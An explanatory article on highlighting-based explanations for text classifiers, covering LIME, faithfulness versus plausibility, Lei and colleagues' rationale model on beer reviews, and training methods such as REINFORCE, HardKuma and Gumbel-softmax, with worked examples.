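# Rationale Models and LIME: Explaining Text Classifiers by Highlighting Input Words

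## Text classifiers and explanations that highlight words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers using a few hundred thousand to many billions of numerical parameters. Nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer by reading those numbers. One common way to explain an answer is to highlight the words in the text that led to it.

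Rationale models and LIME both explain text classification by highlighting input words. A rationale model is a classifier with two parts, one that picks words from the text and one that classifies the text from those words alone. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on a finished classifier. It repeatedly deletes random words from the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. This nine-word film review will illustrate both methods: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb."

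### From text to class probabilities

Before a network can process the review, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector. The network combines these vectors into one final vector, h, and a last layer turns h into one number per class, z = Wᵀh + b, where W and b are learned weights. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) gives this general form for several network designs alike. The numbers in z are known as logits. They can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

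p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the review produces a logit of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Since exp(2.2) is about 9.03 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "positive" is 9.03/10.03, or about 0.90. This probability is more useful for explanation than the label because it can change when the label doesn't. For example, if deleting "plot" lowers the probability to 0.88, the label is still "positive".

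A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, from tokens to output. A method that deletes words needs a forward pass for every altered copy of the text, so the forward pass is the natural unit for measuring its computation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that Kernel SHAP, a close relative of LIME, took about 3.47 seconds on an A100 graphics processor to produce one explanation for a classifier of moderate size, using 200 altered copies of the text. This was more than 150 times as long as a single forward pass.

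### Three kinds of classifier

The amount of computation a forward pass takes depends on the network, and the networks in this literature differ in size by a factor of more than 100,000.

The smallest of these classifiers are recurrent networks, which process the text one word at a time and update a state, h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), where x_t is the vector for word t. The state after the last word goes to the output layer. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) compared two such networks, with 323,000 and 644,000 parameters, on beer reviews.

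Fine-tuned encoders are the next largest classifiers, and BERT is the best known of them. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the tokens and having the network predict them from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the parameters using labelled examples of one task. For classification, BERT's tokenizer puts a special token in front of the text, and one new layer classifies the text from the final vector at that position. That vector has 768 entries in the smaller version of BERT, so a two-class task adds 1,536 weights to a network of about 110 million parameters. The larger version has 340 million parameters.

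The third option is to prompt a large language model with billions of parameters, which needs no training. The user describes the task and adds the text to be classified. The prompt is called few-shot if it includes solved examples and zero-shot if it doesn't. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) uses this approach with models including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *System1-Arena* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as a classifier and reply with only the label, then provides the input, a question and the permitted answers.

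A language model of this kind outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the class probabilities have to be computed from these. *System1-Arena* reads off the probabilities of the label tokens at the position where the answer starts, and counts "Yes" together with "yes". *TabSHAP* (2026) describes a more general version, which adds up the probabilities of all the spellings of each label and divides by the total for all labels. If "positive" and "Positive" together get 0.72 and the two spellings of "negative" get 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over irrelevant tokens, the probability of the positive class is 0.72/0.80, again 0.90. This takes one forward pass, plus another for each token of reasoning if the model writes out its reasoning first.

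The probabilities are not always available. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that commercial interfaces typically return only a label, or likelihoods that cannot be compared across providers. LIME can work with the label alone, coded as 1 or 0, but then it misses any shift in probability too small to change the label.

The largest model does not always classify best. Proboszcz and Cichosz tested classifiers on 15 collections of biomedical articles, scoring them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Few-shot prompting scored nearly 0.5, about the same as fine-tuned encoders and naïve Bayes, a much older method based on word counts. Valdes Gonzalez compared encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tasks and found the encoders competitive, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the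 cost and delay. Newer models have overtaken all the language models in these two comparisons, so current accuracy figures may differ.

Running times reported for "large language models" can be misleading because the term covers models of very different sizes. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, note that the field has no agreed definition. They propose one based on the amount of training text, which includes BERT and even tinyBERT, a model with 4.4 million parameters. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, also covers BERT under that heading, whereas *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) cites researchers who exclude it because it was not designed to generate text. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, offer a faster substitute for LIME, with "LLM-Based Text Classification" in the subtitle. Every classifier they tested is a BERT or a close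 variant, with 110 to 355 million parameters. The larger Llama model has about 200 times as many parameters as the biggest of these, so running times measured on them don't show how long it takes to explain a prompted model.

### Scores, masks and rationales

A rationale is a subset of the input's words offered as the explanation of a prediction. It is usually written as a mask, a list with a 1 for each word in the subset and a 0 for every other word. Many methods, including LIME, give finer detail by scoring every word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this as the most common form of highlighting and writes the scores as a list a = (a₁, …, a_n), where a_i estimates how much token i mattered to the prediction. If the tokenizer has split a word into pieces, the pieces' scores can be added to get the word's score.

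Getting from scores to a mask takes a rule. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use two. The top-k rule keeps the k words with the highest scores, wherever they stand. The contiguous rule adds up the scores in every unbroken stretch of k words and keeps the stretch with the highest total. Here are both, with k = 3 and invented scores for the class "positive":

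| | The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Top-k mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contiguous mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top-k rule selects "but", "acting" and "superb", with a total score of 0.82. The contiguous rule selects "acting is superb", which totals 0.70, while the next-best phrase, "but the acting", totals 0.28. The contiguous phrase is easier to read, but it includes "is", which has little weight, instead of "but", which has more. Negative scores also require a choice between ranking words by signed score or by absolute value. The word "thin" counts against the positive class, so neither mask includes it, but ranking by absolute value would place it second and replace "acting" in the top-k mask.

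Someone also has to choose k. A smaller k makes the rationale quicker to read but leaves out more of the evidence. Jain and colleagues kept 20% of the words in single sentences from film reviews, which average 17 words, so each rationale had about three words. For full reviews, which average 728 words, they kept 30%, or nearly 220 words.

Scoring each word separately also misses how words interact, whichever rule turns the scores into a mask. In "not bad", the two words matter as a pair, and a single score for "not" can't express that. Sun describes methods that address this by scoring pairs of tokens, but they produce a table of scores instead of a list.

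### Built-in and post hoc explanations

A rationale model masks words before it classifies the text. One network, the selector, chooses which words to keep, and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, call this design "select-then-predict". The selected words, or rationale, serve as an explanation that is built into the classifier. A word outside the rationale cannot have influenced the predictor, because the predictor never received it. However, how the predictor used the words it received is as opaque as in any other network.

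Post hoc methods explain a classifier after it has been trained without regard to explanation. LIME is one, as are methods that compute scores from a network's internal gradients. These methods require no retraining, so the classifier keeps its accuracy. But the classifier used the whole text, and the scores are an outside estimate of which parts affected its prediction.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. They warn against assuming that built-in explanations are reliable and post hoc ones are not. Their example is attention, the weights with which a network combines its tokens. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

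### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones, which many papers do not clearly do. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing, which in practice often means it highlights the words they would have marked themselves.

A highlight can be plausible but unfaithful, or faithful but implausible. Most readers would accept a highlight on "superb" as the reason for a positive verdict on a review. If the classifier had instead relied on the word "but", having learned that reviews containing it tend to end well, that highlight would be unfaithful. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes a similar case, in which BERT came near human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. One research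 group then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. Once researchers removed those cues, BERT did little better than guess. A faithful highlight on the original test would have marked "not", which readers would have found an implausible reason for the answer.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives a real example of such a highlight. A classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. The training data support this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An implausible but faithful explanation can therefore be the most useful kind,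 because it shows that people should not trust the classifier.

An explanation is dangerous when it looks sensible but is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending because of such an explanation. They also show why watching people use explanations cannot establish faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight was random. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not work either, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore work on the model, for example by deleting the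 highlighted words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests on every input, since any explanation simplifies, and they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### Rationales marked by people

The word "rationale" entered this field with the roles reversed: people marked the words, and the marks helped to train the classifier. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, took 1,800 film reviews, and one of the authors highlighted the phrases that supported each verdict, between eight and nine per review on average. For each highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review without it. They then trained a linear classifier, which scores a review x as a weighted sum w·x, to be less sure of the copy v than of the original. For a positive review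 the condition is

w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where μ is a margin they tuned on held-out data. At the largest training size the extra condition raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. For three of the four people whom they timed, marking phrases as well as the verdict took roughly twice as long as giving the verdict alone.

The annotators differed in what they marked. Some averaged about 5 phrases per review and others more than 11, and in a few cases two annotators marked overlapping words as support for opposite verdicts. Plausibility is usually measured by agreement with human marks, so the score depends on one person's choices when other choices would also be defensible.

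In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues and Lei and colleagues reversed the arrangement by having software mark the words for people to read. Lei and colleagues trained their model without human marks, using only the reviewers' ratings and a penalty on selections that were long or broken up.

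## How a rationale model selects words and predicts from them

The rationale model that Lei and colleagues published in 2016 became the standard design, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still introduces rationale extraction by describing it. The model has two networks, a selector and a predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the generator and the encoder. The selector gives every word a probability of being kept, then draws a mask at random according to those probabilities. The predictor makes its prediction from the kept words.

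Their main test was to predict drinkers' ratings of beers from the text of their reviews. They rescaled the ratings from 0 to 5 stars to between 0 and 1, so the predictor outputs a number, not a class. Adding a softmax layer to the predictor and changing the measure of error makes the model a classifier. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) write it in that form in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*.

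### The selector

The selector starts with two recurrent networks, one running through the text from left to right and the other from right to left. At word t, the state of the first network summarises the text up to that word, and the state of the second summarises the text from that word on. One more layer turns the two states into a probability:

p(z_t = 1 | x) = σ(w·[h→_t ; h←_t] + b)

Here x is the text, z_t is the mask's entry for word t, h→_t and h←_t are the two states, w and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the states depend on the surrounding text, "superb" can get a high probability in one review and a low one in another.

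The simpler version of the selector draws each word's mask entry independently, so the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities of its entries. In the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the selector might keep "acting" with probability 0.8, the "is" after it with probability 0.5, "superb" with probability 0.9 and each of the other six words with probability 0.1. The probability of keeping exactly "acting is superb" is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.19. The mask that keeps "acting" and "superb" but drops "is" has the same probability.

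Independent draws cannot tie words together. Suppose a selector should keep both words of "not bad" half the time and neither word the other half. The best it can do with independent draws is to give each word a probability of 0.5, and then half of all draws will split the pair. The recurrent version of the selector solves this by drawing the words in order and carrying a record of earlier draws, s_t, along the text:

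p(z_t = 1 | x, z_1, …, z_{t−1}) = σ(w·[h→_t ; h←_t ; s_{t−1}] + b)

The probability for "bad" can rise to nearly 1 if the draw kept "not" and fall to nearly 0 if it dropped "not". Lei and colleagues used a record of only 30 numbers, so the recurrent selector is not much larger than the independent one, with 358,000 parameters compared with 323,000.

All the recurrent networks in the model are of a type that Lei (2017) describes at length in *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*. This type of network builds features from pairs of words that need not be adjacent, such as "not" and "good" in "not that good".

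### The predictor

The predictor is an ordinary recurrent network that runs over the rationale and computes the rating from its last state. Bastings and colleagues delete words by multiplying each word's vector by its mask entry, so a dropped word becomes a vector of zeros. The network still takes a step for each zero vector, so it can use the positions of the dropped words but not the words themselves. Random draws are needed only during training. At test time, Bastings and colleagues use the most likely mask value for each word, so the same text always gets the same rationale.

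The predictor receives only the selected words, but the selector processes the whole text, so its choice of words can carry information about all of it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports that under strict length limits, the selector tended to pick colour words from beer reviews. The two networks can use these words as a private code for good and bad ratings, a failure called degeneration.

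### The cost of a selection

Both networks train together to minimise a single cost. For a text x with true rating y and a mask z, it is

cost(z, x, y) = (ỹ − y)² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where ỹ is the rating that the predictor computes from the kept words. (If the model predicts several ratings at once, the first term adds up their squared errors.) The second term charges λ₁ for every kept word. The third charges λ₂ for every switch between kept and dropped as one moves through the text, which makes an unbroken phrase cheaper than scattered words. Without the two penalties, nothing would stop the selector from keeping the whole text, as Bastings and colleagues point out.

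For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried λ₁ values of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004, and always set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Here are the penalties for several masks on the film review with λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006:

| Kept words | Number of words | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is thin but" | 3 | 2 | 0.0009 + 0.0012 = 0.0021 |
| "plot", "thin", "acting" | 3 | 6 | 0.0009 + 0.0036 = 0.0045 |
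| "acting is superb" | 3 | 1 | 0.0009 + 0.0006 = 0.0015 |
| The whole review | 9 | 0 | 0.0027 + 0 = 0.0027 |

The penalty for three adjacent words inside the text is less than half the penalty for three scattered ones. It is lower still for "Acting is superb", which ends the text and so needs no switch back. Keeping the whole review also has a lower penalty than keeping three scattered words, so these values of λ would do little to shorten a nine-word text. They suit beer reviews, which average about 145 words. Keeping all 145 gives a penalty of 0.0435, whereas keeping 20 words in two phrases inside the review gives 0.0060 for the words plus 0.0024 for the switches, or 0.0084.

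These penalties and the squared errors they are weighed against are both small. On the scale from 0 to 1, half a star is 0.1, so a prediction that is half a star off has a squared error of 0.01. Adding one word to the edge of an existing phrase adds 0.0003 to the penalty, which is worthwhile if it reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.49 stars. An isolated word adds 0.0015, because it also adds two switches, so it has to reduce the error from 0.50 to about 0.46 stars.

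The penalties do not directly set the length of the rationale, so anyone who wants a certain length has to train the model with several values of λ₁ and see how much text each version keeps. The right values also depend on the task. In a second experiment, on questions from a computing forum, Lei and colleagues needed values of λ₁ between 0.008 and 0.015.

### Why training needs a detour around the mask

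Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the parameter increases, and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor because its output changes smoothly with its parameters when the mask is fixed.

For the selector, the calculation fails at the mask. To draw the mask entry for a word with probability p, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if u is less than p. Suppose u is 0.30 and p is 0.60. Raising p to 0.61 leaves the word in the rationale, so the predictor receives the same input and the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero except where p equals u, where the mask jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient is undefined. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes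 the same obstacle for every network that makes a discrete choice partway through its computation.

The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with p, however, because it weights the cost of each mask by the mask's probability. Lei and colleagues minimise this average. They cannot compute it exactly, since n words allow 2ⁿ masks. That is 512 for the film review but more than 10⁴³ for a beer review of 145 words. They estimate its gradient from a few sampled masks, using a method called REINFORCE that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Writing θ for the selector's parameters and E for an average over masks, the derivation is short:

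∂/∂θ Σ_z p(z|x) cost(z)

= Σ_z cost(z) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ

= Σ_z p(z|x) · cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ

= E[cost(z) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ]

The first step is valid because the cost of a given mask does not depend on θ, which only affects how likely the mask is. The second is valid because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The result is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few masks, computing the expression in brackets for each and taking the mean, without computing a gradient through the mask.

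### Why the estimate is noisy

The estimate is correct on average, but a single draw can point the wrong way. Suppose that only the word "superb" is undecided, with a probability of 0.5, and that the cost is 0.01 if the selector keeps it and 0.05 if not. Let a be the number that σ turns into this probability. The derivative of log p with respect to a is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the draw keeps the word and −0.5 when it drops it. The two possible estimates are

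kept: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

dropped: 0.05 × (−0.5) = −0.025

Their mean is −0.010, which is the true gradient, and since it is negative, training should raise a. But a draw that keeps "superb" gives a positive estimate and makes the word slightly less likely next time, although keeping it was the better choice. This happens because the cost is always positive, so every sampled mask becomes less likely, and masks with a higher cost have their probability reduced more.

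Subtracting a typical cost before multiplying can reduce this noise. With 0.03 subtracted, the two estimates become (−0.02) × 0.5 and 0.02 × (−0.5). Both equal −0.010, so the noise is gone in this example. The subtraction leaves the mean estimate unchanged because the derivative of log p averages to zero over all draws. Wu lists this technique, called a control variate, among the standard ways to reduce the variance of REINFORCE.

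In a real review it cannot remove all the noise. A mask for 145 words has only one cost, which the estimate uses for every word. If a draw keeps "superb" but leaves out three other useful words, the cost is high and counts against "superb" too. The effects of the other words cancel out only over many draws. Wu attributes the high variance to the exponential number of possible structures and the lack of any reward for the intermediate choices. Wu also notes that REINFORCE treats the cost as a black box. It uses the value of the cost but not the predictor's gradients, which could show how the cost would respond to each word.

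Training still worked for Lei and colleagues. Both selectors chose poor rationales in the early passes through the training data, then improved sharply after a few more. The recurrent selector generally learned faster, but the two ended up performing similarly. Lei's thesis still lists variance reduction as future work. Later methods change how the model is trained. HardKuma, from Bastings and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no draws with ones that let gradients through, and FRESH trains the selector and the predictor separately.

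Three Stanford students, Kane, Neeb and Shaw, tried to rebuild the model in different software in *Rationalizing Sentiment Analysis in Tensorflow*. They found that weighting the loss by the log-probability of the draw, as REINFORCE requires, had no effect on their selector. It trained only after they replaced the random draw with a steep but smooth function of the probability. Their paper does not establish whether noise or a programming error caused the problem.

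### Beer reviews and their correlated ratings

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel, and give it an overall rating. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1,586,259 of them, covering about 66,000 beers. The reviews are suitable for testing rationales because each one covers several subjects, with a separate rating for each. A model that predicts the rating for look should select only the words about look.

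The ratings are strongly correlated, though. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of ratings, with a maximum of 79.1% between taste and overall. A beer that smells good usually looks good too, so a model can predict the look rating fairly well from a sentence about smell, and the cost function does not penalise it for doing so. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) points out that rationale models of this kind cannot distinguish the words that truly determine a label from words that merely correlate with it. Kane and colleagues saw this effect directly in versions of their model where prediction error was low even though the selector was not learning and its words were little better than a random choice.

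Lei and colleagues therefore changed the training data. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four ratings. They then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors, where the aspect's rating is out of line with the rest, such as a review of a beer that looks good but smells bad. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, with much weaker correlations. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% after this filtering.

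The results may not carry over to other text collections, because the filtering required separate ratings for the other aspects, which most collections do not have. A model trained on reviews with one label each could learn to select correlated words, and its designers would have no similar way to prevent it.

To check the rationales, Lei and colleagues needed to know what each sentence was about. McAuley and colleagues had already collected these labels for about 1,000 reviews. They first hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the workers' labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, a kappa of 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They then recruited two people who could answer simple questions about beer, and these two labelled the same reviews independently with a kappa of 0.93. Lei and colleagues tested on 994 labelled reviews and used none of the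 labels in training.

### Precision on the beer reviews

Precision here is the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. Lei and colleagues compared both versions of their selector with a support vector machine and a neural network with attention. The support vector machine is a linear classifier that scores single words and pairs of adjacent words, and they selected the highest-scoring ones. For the neural network, they selected the words with the largest attention weights. They tuned all the methods to select similar amounts of text.

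| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Rationale model, independent selector | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Rationale model, recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Share of words selected | 13–14% | 7% | 7% |

The recurrent selector kept 14% of the words for appearance, or about 20 words in a review of average length, and fewer than one of those fell outside the right sentences. Kane and colleagues estimate that about 18% of randomly chosen words would fall inside them. The recurrent selector was only about one percentage point better than the independent one, so tying the draws together added little on this task. The penalty on switches already favours phrases with either selector.

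Precision usually falls as a method selects more text, because it selects the easiest words first. In Lei's thesis, the attention model's precision for appearance falls from 89.1% when it selects 1% of the words to 71.6% when it selects 17%. Even its best precision, with one or two words per review, is lower than the rationale model's with 20.

Bastings and colleagues also reproduced the result with their own version of the model, trained with REINFORCE, obtaining 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for the three aspects. The Stanford students' best version reached only 54% on appearance, but they ran out of time to tune it.

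### What precision leaves out

High precision shows that the selector learned from ratings alone which parts of a review discuss an aspect. That is a real achievement, since the training data did not label "head" and "amber" as words about look or "malt" as a word about smell. But the precision labels mark the subject of whole sentences, while the model selects single words, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the rationale for a five-star look is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Every word in that phrase counts as correct, including "a". A selector that kept only "a" and "color" would also score 100%, although neither word shows whether the reviewer liked the colour.

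The colour-word code in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* would also pass this test. Words like "yellow" and "dark-brown" normally appear in sentences about a beer's appearance, so precision would be high even if the two networks were using them as arbitrary signals.

Precision also doesn't count what the selector missed. If a review praises a beer's foam in one sentence and criticises its colour in another, a rationale taken entirely from the first sentence still has perfect precision. Because precision compares the rationale with labels that people supplied, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. It doesn't show how the predictor used the words it received or whether the predicted rating was right.

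### How well the kept words predict

Prediction error separately tests whether the rationale contains enough information. Lei and colleagues trained a model to predict all the ratings at once and varied the penalties to obtain rationales of different lengths. With full reviews, their best network had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to a typical error of just under half a star. The rationale model came close to this while keeping only a small part of the text. But its 220,000 training reviews had not been filtered to reduce the correlation between ratings, so words about one aspect could help to predict another.

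Shorter texts have fewer words that a model can safely ignore. Bastings and colleagues also trained the REINFORCE version to classify single sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was 42.2% when it kept around 40% of the words, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that used the full sentence.

Lei and colleagues' second task has no labelled sentences. It uses questions from AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and the goal is to rank 20 candidate questions by their similarity to a given one. The predictor turns each question into a vector, and similar questions should get similar vectors. The questions often include long passages of irrelevant detail, so a good rationale might work better than the full text. Lei and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the truly similar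 questions are near the top.

On the test questions, the model scored 53.0 using the full body of the question and 60.0 using the title alone. With the recurrent selector, it scored 54.6 using about 12% of the words and 55.6 using about 33%. Some of the selected rationales consisted of error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help identify questions about the same fault. The advantage over the full body is small and depends on the settings. Lei's thesis gives test scores for 41 training runs with different penalties and other settings, and only 11 beat 53.0.

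## Training the selector more reliably

REINFORCE gives the selector noisy gradients because it uses a single loss for the whole mask to evaluate every word in it. Later researchers tried several alternatives. HardKuma and Gumbel-softmax make the mask change smoothly with the selector's parameters, so ordinary gradients can pass through it. FRESH trains the selector and the predictor separately. DiffMask and input mask optimisation fit a mask to an already trained classifier, so they lose the guarantee that the prediction was computed from the selected words alone.

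### HardKuma

Bastings and colleagues replaced the selector's yes-or-no draw, which blocks the gradient, with a draw that can also give values between 0 and 1. The new draw still gives exactly 0 some of the time, so the selector can drop a word completely.

The starting point is the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector computes a and b for each word instead of a single probability. The chance of drawing a value below k is

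F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ

This distribution never produces exactly 0 or 1. Bastings and colleagues therefore stretch it over a slightly wider range, here −0.1 to 1.1, and clip the result, so that negative values become 0 and values above 1 become 1. To draw a mask entry h, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

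Take a word with a = b = 0.5. Its stretched value t is negative when k is below 0.1/1.2, or 0.083, and F(0.083) is about 0.157. It is above 1 when k exceeds 1.1/1.2, or 0.917, which has a probability of about 0.206. So the draw drops the word 15.7% of the time, keeps it whole 20.6% of the time and gives a fraction the other 63.7%. Here are three draws:

| u | k | t | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
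| 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.90 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

All the randomness is in u, which does not depend on the selector, so the program can hold u fixed and compute how h changes with a and b. At u = 0.50, raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 raises h from 0.575 to 0.583. The predictor then receives slightly more of the word and its loss changes slightly, which gives each word its own gradient. At u = 0.10, the same small change leaves h at 0 and the gradient is zero, but other draws for the same word will give values of h between 0 and 1.

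The drawback is that some words are only partly included. A mask entry of 0.575 shrinks the word's vector without removing it. This can also happen at test time, when Bastings and colleagues use whichever outcome is most likely (0, 1 or a fraction). If it is a fraction, they use the mean of the unstretched distribution, which is about 0.53 for a = b = 0.5. They count partly included words as selected, so the predictor still receives none of the words outside the rationale.

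### Setting the length in advance

HardKuma also makes it easier to control how much text the model keeps. The chance that a word survives at all is 1 − P(h = 0), so the expected number of kept words is

Σ_i (1 − P(h_i = 0))

If all nine words of the film review had a = b = 0.5, the expected number of kept words would be 9 × 0.843, or about 7.6. This number can be computed without sampling and changes smoothly with a and b. When the draws are independent, a similar formula gives the expected number of switches between kept and dropped words. For two neighbouring words with these parameters, it is 2 × 0.157 × 0.843, or about 0.26.

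Lei and colleagues had to fix the price of a word, λ₁, and then find out how much text the trained model kept. Bastings and colleagues fix the amount of text and let training find the price. They use a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning a constraint into a cost:

max over λ, min over the networks' parameters: prediction loss + λ(R − r)

Here R is the expected share of words kept and r is the target. When the selector keeps too many words, R − r is positive, so the maximisation raises λ and the penalty for keeping words increases. When it keeps too few, λ falls. The same technique made the REINFORCE version unstable, and in some runs that version selected every word.

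On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for look, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, keeping 13%, 7% and 7% of the words. The improvement over REINFORCE was largest for palate, where Bastings and colleagues' own REINFORCE version reached 80.5%. HardKuma also beat REINFORCE on single sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy over five classes was 45.8% when it kept about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for the full-text classifier. Most of the words it dropped from these sentences were neutral in sentiment.

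### Gumbel-softmax selection

Most later rationale models use a different smooth draw. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) developed it for neural networks in general in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It starts from a method that selects each option with exactly the right probability. The program takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds random noise g = −log(−log u), and picks the option with the highest total. Here u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a new draw for each option.

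Picking the highest total is still a jump, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax. For a word that the selector keeps with probability p, the mask entry becomes

h = σ(d/τ), where d = log p − log(1 − p) + g_keep − g_drop

and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose p is 0.6 and the noise is 0.2 for keeping and 1.0 for dropping. Then d is 0.405 − 0.8, or about −0.395, so the exact method would drop the word. The soft value h is 0.48 at a temperature of 5, 0.40 at a temperature of 1 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. Only the lowest of these temperatures gives something close to a real mask.

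A low temperature brings back the noise, however. The gradient of h with respect to d is h(1 − h)/τ, and the table compares it for a tie (d = 0) and a clearer result (d = −1.5):

| Temperature | Gradient at d = 0 | Gradient at d = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.000003 |

At a temperature of 5, every draw gives nearly the same gradient, while at 0.1 a few near-ties give huge gradients and the other draws give almost none. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which lower temperatures reduce the estimate's bias but increase its variance. The usual compromise is to start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

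Rationale models often add a second approximation, the straight-through gradient. The predictor receives a hard mask of zeros and ones, but the program computes the selector's gradient as if the predictor had received the soft mask. Every word is either fully kept or fully removed, which is an advantage over HardKuma, but the gradient is no longer correct even on average.

Jang and colleagues tested the soft and straight-through versions on images of handwritten digits, using networks with yes-or-no units. On one task, the error measure was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with the soft version and 59.3 with the straight-through version. On another, the errors were 112.2, 105.0 and 111.5, so the straight-through version lost nearly all of the improvement over REINFORCE. The results show that a hard mask can increase error, although these networks were not rationale models.

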